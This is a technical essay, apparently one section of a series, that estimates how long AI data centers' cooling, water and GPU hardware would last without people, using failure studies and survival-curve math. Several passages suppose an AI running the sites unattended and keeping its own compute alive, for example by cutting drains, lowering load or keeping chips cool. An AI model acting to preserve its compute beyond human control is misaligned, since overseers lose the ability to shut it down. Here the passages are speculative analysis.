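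The best measurements come from a 2017 experiment reported in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers and timed how long the processors took to start throttling, or slowing themselves down to produce less heat. These are the times for the most powerful model.

| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45°C | Coolant at 20°C |
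|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

These processors were rated at 160 watts, so a modern GPU would probably throttle sooner. In *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* (late 2025), ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, invited researchers to test chips of up to 1,000 watts, because nobody had published acceptable rates of warming for the most powerful ones. Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling, claims in *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* that a high-power chip can reach its limit in less than a second. That may be true of a chip already running close to its limit, but Vertiv gives no measurement.

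Throttling cuts a chip's power use and can stop its temperature from rising, as it did in the 2017 experiment, where the processors kept running but were of little practical use. Hot chips leak current, which adds heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip shuts off to prevent damage. Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs typically slow down at 85 to 90°C and shut off a few degrees above that.

According to *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023), ordinary cold plates, the metal plates that carry coolant across a chip, allow only seconds after a pump failure. Plates in which the coolant boils allow 30 to 60 seconds, and submerging servers in a tank of liquid allows minutes, often tens of minutes.

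### When the cooling doesn't restart

Cooling pauses for up to a minute while the generators start, according to Davis and Bizo. An air-cooled room easily gets through this pause, but a rack with cold plates may not unless its pumps have battery power.

The chillers take longer to restart. Lin and colleagues assume 12 minutes, and a tank of cold water can cover that gap. For a 100-megawatt site whose water can warm by 10°C, the ride-through formula gives a tank of about 1,700 cubic meters. Covering a full day would take more than 200,000 cubic meters, so these tanks can cover a restart but add almost nothing to the lag. In *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, Wild (2026) modeled a site with neither tanks nor UPS power for its cooling, and temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. Battery power for the pumps and fans helped somewhat, and stored cold water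 helped most. The model's predictions for the tanks were within 0.2°C of measurements from a real test.

A chiller may also fail to restart. Wild, an engineer at the consultancy Cundall, describes chillers in Sydney that restarted when the water was already so hot that the pressure inside them rose too high, and they shut down again after a few minutes. Microsoft had a similar failure in the same area on August 30, 2023, when a dip in grid voltage tripped the chillers at one of its data centers. The night shift of three was too small to restart them all by hand before the water became too warm for them to start, so Microsoft had to shut down servers to reduce the heat.

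At an abandoned site, the servers would have shut themselves off instead. The water might then have cooled enough for the chillers to start, but only if their controls kept retrying the start. The servers would still have stayed off until something turned them back on. An unattended grid might have several voltage dips in its last hours, and each could stop the cooling even at a site with full fuel tanks.

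Spare equipment doesn't always prevent cooling failures. On Britain's first 40°C day, in July 2022, several redundant cooling systems at a Google data center in London failed together, and Google switched off part of the site to protect its machines. Such failures seem to be uncommon at staffed sites. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, an executive at NTT, which has more than 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled capacity in the United States, said the company had not yet had a major failure.

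### Dry coolers and cooling towers

Once the cooling is running steadily, how long it lasts depends largely on whether it uses up water. A dry cooler is a large outdoor radiator with fans, and hardly any coolant escapes from its closed loop. Racks that accept warm coolant can often rely on dry coolers alone, and NVIDIA says that warmer water reduces or removes the need for chillers in many climates. A site without chillers has no refrigeration machines to trip, only pumps and fans. The fans adjust automatically as the load changes. In one of the two computer models compared in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a dry cooler brought its water back to within 0.1°C of the 45°C target less than seven minutes after each sudden change in load.

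A cooling tower loses water all the time. Evaporating a cubic meter carries away about 670 kilowatt-hours of heat. The tower also has to drain some water regularly, because the minerals left behind would otherwise form scale. Stored water therefore lasts

hours = *V* × 670 × (1 − *b*) / *P*

where *V* is the volume in cubic meters, *b* is the fraction drained, and *P* is the heat in kilowatts. If a 100-megawatt site drains a fifth of its water, it uses about 187 cubic meters an hour. An Olympic swimming pool's worth, 2,500 cubic meters, would last it a little over 13 hours.

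Sites with cooling towers commonly store around 12 to 48 hours of water, although some depend on a well or a second water main. For this site, 48 hours would take almost 9,000 cubic meters. A site with three days of diesel and 12 hours of water could run out of water first, unless the mains kept flowing. An AI could save a fifth of the water by turning off the drains, but more scale would build up. Cutting the heat to a tenth would make 12 hours of water last five days.

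### How long the mains keep flowing

City water can keep flowing after the grid fails because utilities store it in elevated tanks that drain by gravity, and many of their pumping stations have generators. Many systems store roughly a day's normal demand. But in the August 2003 blackout, the pumping stations serving Cleveland lost power, and about 1.5 million people lost water or most of their water pressure.

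At full load, our data center would use about as much water in a day as a town of 15,000 people, and could empty a million-gallon water tower by itself in about 20 hours. If everyone died, most household demand would disappear, but leaks and taps left running would still drain the tanks.

Treatment plants need electricity, chemicals and regular filter cleaning. A cooling tower doesn't need drinkable water, so losing the treatment plants would matter less than losing the pumps. Dirty water would eventually clog the tower, but probably not within the first few days. An unattended supply might last from a few hours to a few days after the grid failed, depending mostly on the local tanks and the fuel at the pumping stations. Any survivors could refuel those stations or bring water by truck, but delivering 187 cubic meters an hour would take about six large tanker loads every hour.

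### Parts that clog and wear out

A closed cooling loop can deteriorate for a long time before any chip gets hot. As a filter clogs, the pumps speed up to keep the coolant moving, which holds the chips at the right temperature but uses up the pumps' spare capacity. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* describes a loop in which this was happening and the flow in one branch had already begun to fall.

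Coolant needs maintenance too. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* describes an ASHRAE bulletin from May 2026 on faults that don't appear when a loop starts up but cause damage months later. Most loops use water with about 25% propylene glycol, and changing that mixture affects how well the coolant flows and carries heat. Trapped air may not come out of the liquid until weeks after start-up, and it can damage pumps and speed up corrosion. Badly treated stainless steel releases iron that clogs the tiny channels in cold plates. Years of normal operation would probably expose most of these faults before a collapse, but a new site would still have them.

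Seals leak slowly. If a loop has 50 liters in reserve and loses half a liter a day, it lasts about three months before air gets in or the pumps shut down on low pressure. Davis and Bizo warn that a leak inside a server can short-circuit the electronics immediately, and that repairs are likely to require shutting down every machine on that loop.

Pump and fan bearings usually last for years, and many sites have spare units that take over automatically. According to Malik, the power swings that damage generators also make cooling systems malfunction or wear out early. Dust and pollen collect on the outdoor coils of dry coolers and air-cooled chillers, so the coils need cleaning perhaps once or twice a year. Cooling towers need more attention because algae and scale can build up within weeks if nobody replaces the treatment chemicals.

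### Low loads and cold weather

A chip's temperature above the outside air is roughly proportional to its heat output. This gives a simple measure of how far the cooling can deteriorate before the chips throttle:

*F* = (*T*max − *T*out) / (*G* × *L*)

*T*max is the throttling temperature and *T*out is the outside temperature. *G* is the temperature difference between the chip and the outside air when everything works at full load, and *L* is the load as a fraction of full. An *F* of 2 means the cooling could lose half its effectiveness before the chips slowed down.

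*A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) reports a gap of 20 to 30°C for a liquid-cooled GPU cluster at a Canadian radio telescope, where each rack draws 7 kilowatts. The gap is probably larger for a dense AI rack. With a gap of 40°C and throttling at 85°C, *F* is 1.25 on a 35°C day. It rises to 2.1 at 0°C, and to 8.5 if the load is also cut to a quarter. In winter, a site could therefore lose most of its fans and still cool a quarter of its usual load, as long as coolant still reached the chips. Summer would be more dangerous, and an AI that had kept its chips busy through the winter might have to switch many of them off by June.

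Coolant can also freeze in very cold weather. A mix with 25% glycol starts to freeze at about −10°C, and plain water in outdoor pipes freezes sooner. The chips' heat normally prevents this, so cutting their load sharply can make freezing more likely. Abilene had trouble with its liquid cooling in winter even with staff on site.

### Cooling a few machines without pumps

Some designs can move heat away from a chip without a pump. In some, boiling coolant produces vapor that rises to a cooler surface, condenses and flows back. In some immersion tanks, the liquid circulates because warm liquid rises. The heat still has to get outdoors. A surface 30°C warmer than still air gives off about 300 watts per square meter, so a 450-watt gaming GPU needs about 1.5 square meters of metal fins. An NVL72 rack would need around 450 square meters, far more than any standard rack has.

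An abandoned data hall could also lose some heat through its roof and walls. A well-insulated hall measuring 100 by 50 meters and 8 meters high would lose about 44 kilowatts if the air inside were 20°C warmer than outside. That is a third of the heat an NVL72 produces, but enough to cool four 10-kilowatt servers with their own working fans. A single air-cooled machine therefore doesn't need building-wide cooling.

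### How long cooling lasts

The ranges below assume the site still has electricity. They are judgments, and the long ones for unattended sites are the least certain because operators don't normally leave cooling systems running until they fail.

| Cooling system | People present | Nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates, with all pumps stopped | Seconds to a minute or so, unless staff restart a pump | Seconds to a minute or so |
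| Cooling towers, after the mains fail | 12 to 48 hours, or longer with water deliveries | 12 to 48 hours at full load; 5 to 20 days at a tenth of it |
| Closed loop with air-cooled chillers | Years, with spare parts | Weeks to months |
| Closed loop with dry coolers only | Years, with spare parts | Months to about a year at full load; perhaps several years at a tenth of it |
| One air-cooled machine in a large or well-ventilated room | Years | Probably years, until its fans fail or clog |

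## Hardware failure without repair crews or spare parts

If power and cooling stayed on but nobody repaired anything, half of the world's AI servers (single computers, commonly with eight GPUs each) would probably stop working within one to five years. Most faults that interrupt AI work do no lasting damage, so this estimate assumes that software could restart machines that hang. With technicians on site but no new chips, half of the GPUs could keep working for about seven years, and perhaps much longer.

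### Faults that a restart clears

Training a large model splits one calculation among thousands of GPUs, each running its own copy of the training program. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first require a reset, repair or replacement. The first group includes memory errors that stop one program but leave the GPU usable, and brief network dropouts that leave the programs waiting for one another. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, it resolved 73%.

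Many of the remaining failures need only a reset. Most servers have a small separate controller that can switch the machine off and on again, so software can do this without anyone in the building. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam et al., 2024) reports that the most common fault in IBM's Vela cluster was a slowdown in the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, and that a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time.

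Automated recovery from hardware failures can improve quickly. In *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced hardware, the share of failures resolved without human intervention rose from 43% in March to 98% in July. But this figure probably counts a failure as resolved once software has moved the training job to a healthy machine. The broken machines still had to wait for outside firms to service their chips. At an abandoned site, no one would repair them, so each move would use up another healthy machine.

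Software also has to detect a fault before it can respond to it. ByteDance logged 38,236 failures with an explicit error in three months and another 5,948 without one, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026). A machine that fails without an explicit error may hang or slow down.

### Two and a half years of errors on Delta

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of system logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The researchers searched the logs for ten kinds of serious GPU error and merged identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds. Their main results cover 848 GPUs in 206 servers, which had 63,253 errors, an average of one for every 67 hours that a server was running.

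Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time because recovery from an error took 0.3 hours on average. If each error had destroyed a server, half of the servers would have been gone in two days. More than 60% of the errors were a type of memory error that affected only four GPUs, and 99% of those memory errors occurred on one of the four.

Delta shows how much depends on automatic resets. Its GPU control processors stopped responding 2,136 times, or about once per 1,979 hours of running time per server, and staff normally had to reboot the server by hand. If the errors had been evenly spread and nothing had rebooted the servers, half of them would have hung within about two months.

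Cui and colleagues counted errors but don't give a total for GPUs that failed permanently. They say that six GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors and four couldn't replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, and that staff probably replaced these GPUs. Even if these were ten different GPUs, they made up only 1.2% of Delta's GPUs over 855 days, or about 0.5% a year. The true failure rate must be higher, because this figure leaves out GPUs that failed for other reasons. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, so GPUs that an AI company runs day and night would probably fail more often.

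### Where "2 to 5% a month" comes from

Gershon and colleagues report that about 2% of IBM's servers crashed per month on average over two years, and 5% in the worst case. The average is the better guide to a long decline. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping AI models running through hardware failures, cites these figures as 2 to 5% of servers having a hardware failure each month.

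IBM's figure counts only failures that crashed the whole server. The main cause was the board that holds the GPUs, and a less common one was the links and switches that connect GPUs inside the server. In both cases IBM had to remove the machine from the cluster until someone, usually the vendor, fixed or replaced it. IBM's own staff could replace faulty memory modules more quickly.

Nearly all of these crashes would be permanent at an abandoned site. The figure excludes GPUs that failed without crashing their server, and it may count a bad server several times. It is still the best available proxy for permanent server losses, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

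### One GPU or a server of eight

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the total as 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. That is about one every three hours. Meta blamed faulty GPUs for 148 of them and GPU memory for another 72. Scaled up to a year, the rate per GPU is

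(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

An eight-GPU server has eight chances to fail. If any one GPU failure puts the whole server out of action, and the failures are independent, the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − 0.09)⁸ ≈ 53%

or about 6% a month. The same formula run backward turns IBM's 2% a month per server into about 3% a year per GPU.

| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Per GPU, per year | Per eight-GPU server, per month |
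|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Memory faults that probably led to a replacement | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gershon and colleagues, average | Server crash | 3% | 2% |
| Gershon and colleagues, worst case | Server crash | 7% | 5% |
| Meta's Llama 3 run | Interruption blamed on a GPU or its memory | 9% | 6% |

In the same units, Meta's rate is about three times IBM's average. Some of the difference is probably real, since IBM's cluster used the older A100, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s. But Meta's rate counts interruptions, and some of the interrupted GPUs must have worked again after a reset. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. So 9% a year is probably too high for permanent losses.

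The 53% figure also depends on counting a server as dead when only one of its eight GPUs has failed. Software can often ignore the failed GPU and use the other seven, as long as the board they share still works.

### How fast an unrepaired fleet shrinks

If a constant fraction *r* of the remaining machines fails each month, the share still running after *n* months is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and half have failed after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *r*) months.

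| Failures per month | Half gone after | Left after one year | Left after five years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 3% | 23 months | 69% | 16% | 3% |
| 5% | 14 months | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

The real decline would probably start more slowly than this. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on a simulator of failures in AI clusters, cites earlier findings that a small proportion of servers cause most of the recurring failures. Repairs don't always work, so a bad server can go back into service and crash again, adding to the monthly rate each time. In an abandoned fleet, nobody would put it back into service, so it would add only one failure.

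If a tenth of the servers fail at a rate of 11% a month and the rest at 1%, the average failure rate starts at 2%, as in the first row, but falls as the bad servers drop out. Half the fleet has then failed after about 58 months instead of 34.

Aging could make the ten-year column too optimistic. Hardware typically fails often when new, less often after that, and more often again as it wears out. IBM's two years of data may not reach that last stage. Machines of the same design can also wear out together. On the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge, GPU failures climbed after a few years because small resistors on the cards were corroding, and the laboratory had to replace thousands of cards.

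A site that starts with 400,000 GPUs can lose three-quarters of them before it falls below the 100,000 that count here as one large cluster. If 2% of the remaining GPUs fail each month, that takes a little under six years, provided that no equipment they share fails first.

### When one part stops many chips

A healthy GPU is useless if its network switch fails or its rack's coolant pump stops. A failed storage system can stop a whole cluster, since every machine loads its work from files stored there. Delta had eight system-wide outages in the 855 days, none of them caused by GPUs. Three came from the network, two came from the file system, two were for maintenance, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

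Failures of shared equipment matter more to a single large cluster than to the whole fleet. Borrill reports that at Alibaba, 0.051% of the switches that connect a rack to the network fail each month. One such failure might cut off 16 servers at once, but each server's chance of losing its switch is still only 0.051% a month, a fortieth of IBM's crash rate. Averaged over thousands of sites, these failures barely change how long half the fleet lasts. In one large cluster, however, a single fault in the storage or the main switches could stop all computing there in the first week.

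Operators protect themselves by installing two of anything important, but this works mainly because somebody repairs the first one to fail. Consider two storage controllers with a mean time to failure of five years each, either of which can do the job alone. If a repair takes three days, both are down at once only if the second fails within those three days. The average time until that happens is roughly

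*m*² / (2 × *R*) = 5² / (2 × 3/365) ≈ 1,500 years

where *m* is the mean time to failure and *R* is the repair time. Without repairs, the pair lasts 1.5 × *m*, or seven and a half years. (Both numbers ignore shared faults, such as a bad software update that disables the two controllers together.)

### Why training stops first

A training job has to stop whenever any part of it fails, because every GPU needs the others' results before it can continue. *MCCL* (2026) quotes an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-GPU cluster had a mean time to failure of five years, the first failure would come in under half an hour (five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes). Alibaba's links are much more reliable. Borrill puts their failure rate at 0.057% a month, which implies a mean time to failure of about 146 years per link, but a cluster with 100,000 of them would still have a failure about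 every 13 hours.

One faulty part can slow an entire training job without stopping it. In IBM's cluster, a faulty power card made one server throttle its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150. That server was one of 96 training a model together, and all 768 GPUs slowed to about a third of their normal speed until staff found the problem.

After a failure, the software reloads a saved copy of the model and continues on replacement machines. Pattabiraman and colleagues point out that a job that needs a fixed number of servers stalls once the spares run out. A job written for 4,096 servers might stop when only 4,095 are left, unless something can reconfigure it to run on fewer.

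Inference, which means running a finished model, is much more tolerant of hardware failure. Each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips, from a single GPU to a few hundred, so a failure in one group doesn't affect the others. Sometimes even the affected copy can continue. Li and colleagues simulated the failure of one of 80 Huawei chips running DeepSeek V3. Their software had the model running again without the failed chip in as little as 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for restarting everything.

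DeepSeek V3 contains many specialized parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each word. A failed chip may make some experts unavailable. Li and colleagues tested the effect of losing experts by disabling the ones the model used most. The model's average score on ten sets of questions fell from 68.3% to 68.1% with 1/32 of the experts disabled, to 62.5% with a quarter disabled, and to 54.2% with half disabled. The arithmetic score fell most, from 64% to 11%. When they instead disabled every second expert, which is closer to random failure, the arithmetic score fell only to 52%.

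Training software can handle one failed chip at a time, but not a broken network. When a training run ends, though, nearly all of its chips can still run a model, so this shouldn't count as the end of running compute.

### Two years in a sealed container

Microsoft's Project Natick is the closest thing to a real test of how servers last without repair. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel container filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where nobody could open it for just over two years. Microsoft reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. By its later count, 6 of the 855 servers under the sea had failed, compared with 8 of the 135 on land.

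The submerged servers' failure rate can't be extrapolated over the long term, because at a constant rate half of them would last about 200 years, which is not credible. Six failures are also too few to measure the rate well, since chance alone could make the count as low as 2 or as high as 13. Still, the experiment makes it very plausible that ordinary servers can go two years without repair. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen helped by preventing corrosion. Technicians presumably cause a few of the failures they are called to fix, and Microsoft suspected that the absence of people also helped because nobody was there to bump the equipment.

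AI servers work under more strain than Natick's did. Natick's whole container drew about 240 kilowatts, or roughly 280 watts per server, while a server with eight modern GPUs can draw 10,000 watts. Even Natick's comparison group on land lost only about 0.24% of its servers a month, far less than the 2% in IBM's cluster. An abandoned data center would also contain ordinary air, with oxygen, moisture and dust. Natick also had cold seawater for cooling, a power cable from the shore and operators who could restart a server remotely.

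### What technicians do, and what robots can do

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one AI platform, or about 50 a day. The paper doesn't name the platform's operator, but three of its four authors work at Meta. Simple faults took 5.5 days to resolve on average. Faults that involved the hardware, its built-in software, the monitoring tools and the job scheduler all at once took 36.5 days, partly because they were hard to diagnose.

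A large data center may employ a few dozen to a few hundred people. Much of their work on the computers is small physical jobs, such as pushing a loose cable back in, cleaning the end of an optical fiber, or swapping a fan, disk or power supply. GPU connections can also come loose. On Delta, GPUs lost their connection to their servers 31 times, and Cui and colleagues say the usual causes include contacts loosened by heating and cooling. A reset may help for a while, but someone eventually has to reseat the card.

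Replacing a GPU board is a bigger job. An air-cooled server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so technicians use a lift to get it out of the rack. In a liquid-cooled rack, they also have to disconnect the coolant hoses and reconnect them without leaks.

In 2026, robots can do only a few of these jobs. Robot arms have moved tape cartridges around storage libraries for decades, and some operators have used four-legged robots to check temperatures and read gauges. Microsoft researchers have worked on machines that unplug, clean and refit optical connectors. But no operator seems to run a large AI site without technicians. An AI that controlled such robots could fix some network faults, but it couldn't do much about the GPU boards that caused most of IBM's crashes. Lee's point about the last 1% of a job applies here too, because a robot that can do everything except close a coolant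 valve can't finish the repair.

### How far the spares would go

Operators keep spare machines mainly to replace others during the days they are under repair. IBM holds back about 10% of its servers and refills the pool with new or repaired ones. Without refills, this reserve would last about five months if 2% of servers failed each month, or two months if 5% did. Pattabiraman and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 4,200 servers reserved for a job that needs 4,096, plus 500 more that normally do other work. Cui and colleagues estimate that a month-long job on 800 GPUs would need 5% to 20% more GPUs, depending on how quickly it recovers from each failure.

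Companies publish little about the spare parts they stock, so a site might hold more than this. Even a reserve of 20% would last only 11 months at IBM's average rate. The size of the reserve hardly matters at an abandoned site, because spares already plugged in are part of the fleet and nobody can install the others.

If chip production stopped but technicians stayed, they could combine working GPUs from broken servers to make complete servers. At Meta's failure rate of 9% a year per GPU, half of the eight-GPU servers would have at least one dead GPU after 11 months, but technicians could keep half of the original number of GPUs in use for 7.3 years. At the 3% rate implied by IBM's average, they could do so for almost 23 years, if wear didn't increase the failure rate.

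These are upper limits, because technicians can't always move a single GPU. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, each board has two GPUs and a processor soldered to it, so when one GPU fails, the other usually goes out of service too. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, only half of these pairs would still be intact after 3.7 years. Specialist workshops might be able to separate the GPUs, but IBM's experience suggests even a large company's staff normally leave work on GPU boards to the vendor.

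Fans, power supplies and disks would probably be less of a problem than AI chips, because they are simpler, many more factories make them, and technicians could take a lot of them from broken servers. If trade ended and new parts stopped arriving, technicians would eventually run short of whichever part wears out fastest, and they would have to shut down some working servers to keep others going.

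### Five to seven years, or decades?

Heninger's figure of 5 to 7 years for a GPU, in his AI Impacts post, is close to the 5 or 6 years over which large cloud companies usually write off their servers. Companies choose that period largely because newer machines eventually do so much more work for the same electricity that the old ones aren't worth running. After a collapse, nobody would retire a chip for that reason.

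A typical GPU would probably last longer than the estimated 5 to 7 years. After six years, 57% of GPUs would still work at Meta's failure rate and 83% at IBM's. But a typical server that nobody repairs would fail sooner than the estimate. At IBM's average failure rate, only 23% of servers would still work after six years. This supports Heninger's argument about upkeep for the servers in today's data centers, because their boards, links and connections would mostly fail before the chips did.

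Gwern guesses that half of all semiconductors would last several decades. If "several" means three, that implies a failure rate of 2.3% a year, which is close to the 3% per GPU implied by IBM's average and makes the guess more plausible. Its weak point is the assumption that the rate would stay low for thirty years. The first H100s shipped in 2022, so nobody knows yet how many will last that long.

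Some electronics have lasted for decades without physical repair. The computers on the two Voyager spacecraft have been running since 1977, although engineers had to move some of Voyager 1's software in 2024 after a memory chip failed. Those chips use very little power and have much coarser circuits than a GPU, so they are only weak evidence that GPUs could last as long.

Byrnes's suggestion that an AI should keep its chips cool has better support. Many of the processes that wear out a chip run faster when it is hot. Engineers estimate the effect with

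ratio = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the cooler and hotter temperatures in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy needed to set off the process, often about 0.7 electronvolts. Running a chip at 50°C instead of 80°C would slow such processes by a factor of about 8.5. An AI that cut its load could therefore make its remaining chips last considerably longer, as well as saving fuel.

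The formula doesn't account for repeated heating and cooling, which cracks solder joints. A solar-powered machine that shuts down every night would go through 365 of these cycles a year. Byrnes's machine would need a bigger battery or a lower load to run through the night. Its fan and power supply might also fail years before the GPU, so it would need spares and a robot to fit them.

Chips in storage avoid most of this wear, so Gwern's estimate is most believable for them. But the data stored with them may not last as long, because solid-state drives slowly lose data without power. The industry standard requires a heavily used consumer drive to keep its contents for only one year at 30°C, although most drives probably do much better. After decades in a warehouse, a machine's GPU might still work even though its drive has lost the model's weights.

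## Combining the limits into one estimate

If everyone disappeared, half of the world's AI compute would probably stop within about three days, the last large cluster after one to six weeks, and the last machine after a few years. Estimates like these combine the limits on power, cooling and hardware. The arithmetic is simple, but it gives badly wrong results when one event can cause several failures.

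### Rules for combining survival curves

A site runs only while it has power, cooling and working hardware. If these fail independently, the site's survival curve is the product of theirs:

*S*site(*t*) = *S*power(*t*) × *S*cooling(*t*) × *S*hardware(*t*)

NIST, the American agency for measurement standards, calls this the series model. It works for survival curves of any shape, as long as the failures are independent and the first one stops the whole system. When the failure rates are constant, they add. Suppose power has a mean time to failure of 3 months, cooling 12 months and hardware 36 months. The site's mean time to failure is then

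1 / (1/3 + 1/12 + 1/36) = 2.25 months

Hardware that lasted ten times as long would raise the combined estimate only to 2.4 months, while doubling the life of the power supply would raise it to 3.6 months. Most of the effort is therefore best spent on estimating the layer that fails soonest.

The survival curve for stored fuel or water, unlike the curve for machines, stays at 1 until the tank is empty and then drops to 0. A site therefore can't outlast the first essential supply to run out.

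Alternative power sources combine the other way, because one is enough. If several run side by side and any of them can carry the load, power fails only when they have all failed:

*S*power = 1 − (1 − *S*₁) × (1 − *S*₂) × …

For example, a large gas turbine with fuel has about an 80% chance of running for 30 days, and a solar supply with one inverter and one battery has about an 88% chance. Together they have about a 98% chance of keeping the power on (1 − 0.20 × 0.12).

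Diesel generators don't run alongside the grid, though. They start when it fails, so the two running times add. If the grid lasts 24 hours and the diesel 48, the site has power for 72 hours. NIST calls this a standby model and gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a mean time to failure of 30 months. One computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second that stays off until the first fails raises this to 81%, compared with 70% if both ran from the start. (This assumes that the switch works and that the idle computer doesn't deteriorate.)

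### When one event causes several failures

A shared cause makes the product rule too pessimistic and the rule for alternative sources too optimistic. Suppose a flood has a 20% chance of disabling both power and cooling, and nothing else can go wrong. Each has an 80% chance of surviving, so the product rule gives a 64% chance that both survive. The correct figure is 80%, because multiplying counts the same flood twice. If the flood would disable both of two alternative power sources instead, the rule for alternatives gives a 96% chance that at least one survives, but the correct figure is again 80%.

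To avoid counting a blackout twice, the estimate uses the chance that the cooling works given that the power is on. The cooling times in the earlier table already assume that a site has electricity, so they can be multiplied by the power curve directly.

For alternative sources, engineers often use the beta factor, *β*, which is the fraction of a unit's failures that disable all the similar units too. If each of *n* units fails with probability *Q*, the chance that they all fail is roughly

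*β* × *Q* + ((1 − *β*) × *Q*)^*n*

In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) estimates that about a tenth of failures have a shared cause. The table applies that fraction to diesel generators that each have a 20% chance of failing within two weeks, assuming any one of them could carry the load alone.

| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
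|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

Going from three generators to ten hardly helps, because spares can't bring the total below the 2% that comes from shared causes. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and not sharing controls, power or locations.

The beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses a more detailed model in which *α*ₖ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly *k* units. For three units of which one is enough, the chance of total failure is

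(*α*₁*Q*)³ + 3/2 × (*α*₁*Q*) × (*α*₂*Q*) + *α*₃*Q*

With *Q* = 20% and fractions of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this comes to 1.9%. That is lower than the 2.6% in the table because some of the shared causes leave one generator running.

The lack of data on long outages probably matters more than the choice of model. The NRC's reactor models normally assume that equipment must work for 24 hours, even after an earthquake or storm, when it could be needed for much longer. A value of a tenth could be far too low for a site abandoned for a month, where every engine misses the same oil change.

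Failures can also spread from one unit to the next. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) describes how a power line in Ohio sagged into trees and shut off. An alarm failed, and three more lines sagged into trees over the next hour and a half. The lines were supposed to back one another up, but each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines until they cut out too. A fixed beta factor can't represent how each failure makes the next more likely, so an estimate has to model such cascades directly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* similarly treats fires and earthquakes explicitly and groups only the remaining shared causes together.

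### The average site and the last site

Suppose 1,000 sites each have an independent 1% chance of running for a year. On average ten of them will, so the expected fleet is 1% of its original size. But the chance that at least one site is still running is

1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

Near-total loss of the fleet and near-certain survival of some site are therefore compatible.

A shared cause of failure can make it much less likely that any site survives. Suppose all 1,000 sites use the same control software, which has a 99% chance of containing a bug that stops every one of them within the year. If there is no bug, they all keep running. Each site still has a 1% chance of surviving the year, and the expected number of survivors is still ten, but the chance that any site survives is only 1%.

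Real sites fall between these extremes. The next table divides them into groups that survive or fail together. The expected number of survivors is ten in every row.

| How the 1,000 sites fail | Chance that at least one runs for a year |
|---|---|
| Each independently | 99.996% |
| In 100 groups of ten | 63% |
| In ten groups of 100 | 10% |
| All together | 1% |

Sites differ in how likely they are to last. If ten of 1,000 sites had their own dams and were certain to last, while the other 990 were certain to fail, the average chance of survival would be 1%, but at least one site would be certain to survive. Anyone estimating how long the last site will run should therefore start by looking for unusual sites, because the average reveals little about them.

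If the sites are similar and independent, the same survival curve, *S*(*t*), can be used to estimate when half of them will have stopped and when the last one will stop. Half have stopped when *S*(*t*) falls to 0.5. The chance that any of *N* sites is still running drops to 50% when *S*(*t*) falls to about 0.7/*N*, which is 0.07% for 1,000 sites. At a constant failure rate, half the sites stop within 0.69 times the mean time to failure, and the 50% point for the last of 1,000 sites comes at 7.3 times the mean. Nobody has data on the longest-lived 0.07% of abandoned data centers, so any estimate for the last site depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

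### The procedure

1. Choose the trigger and the survival level, and start the clock at the trigger.
2. Draw a survival curve for each layer, using the actual load and assuming repairs only if people could make them.
3. Add the times of power sources that run in turn. For sources that run side by side, multiply their chances of failing.
4. Multiply the curves for power, cooling and hardware.
5. List the events that could stop several layers or sites at once, and calculate the result with and without each event.
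6. Find when the curve reaches the survival level.

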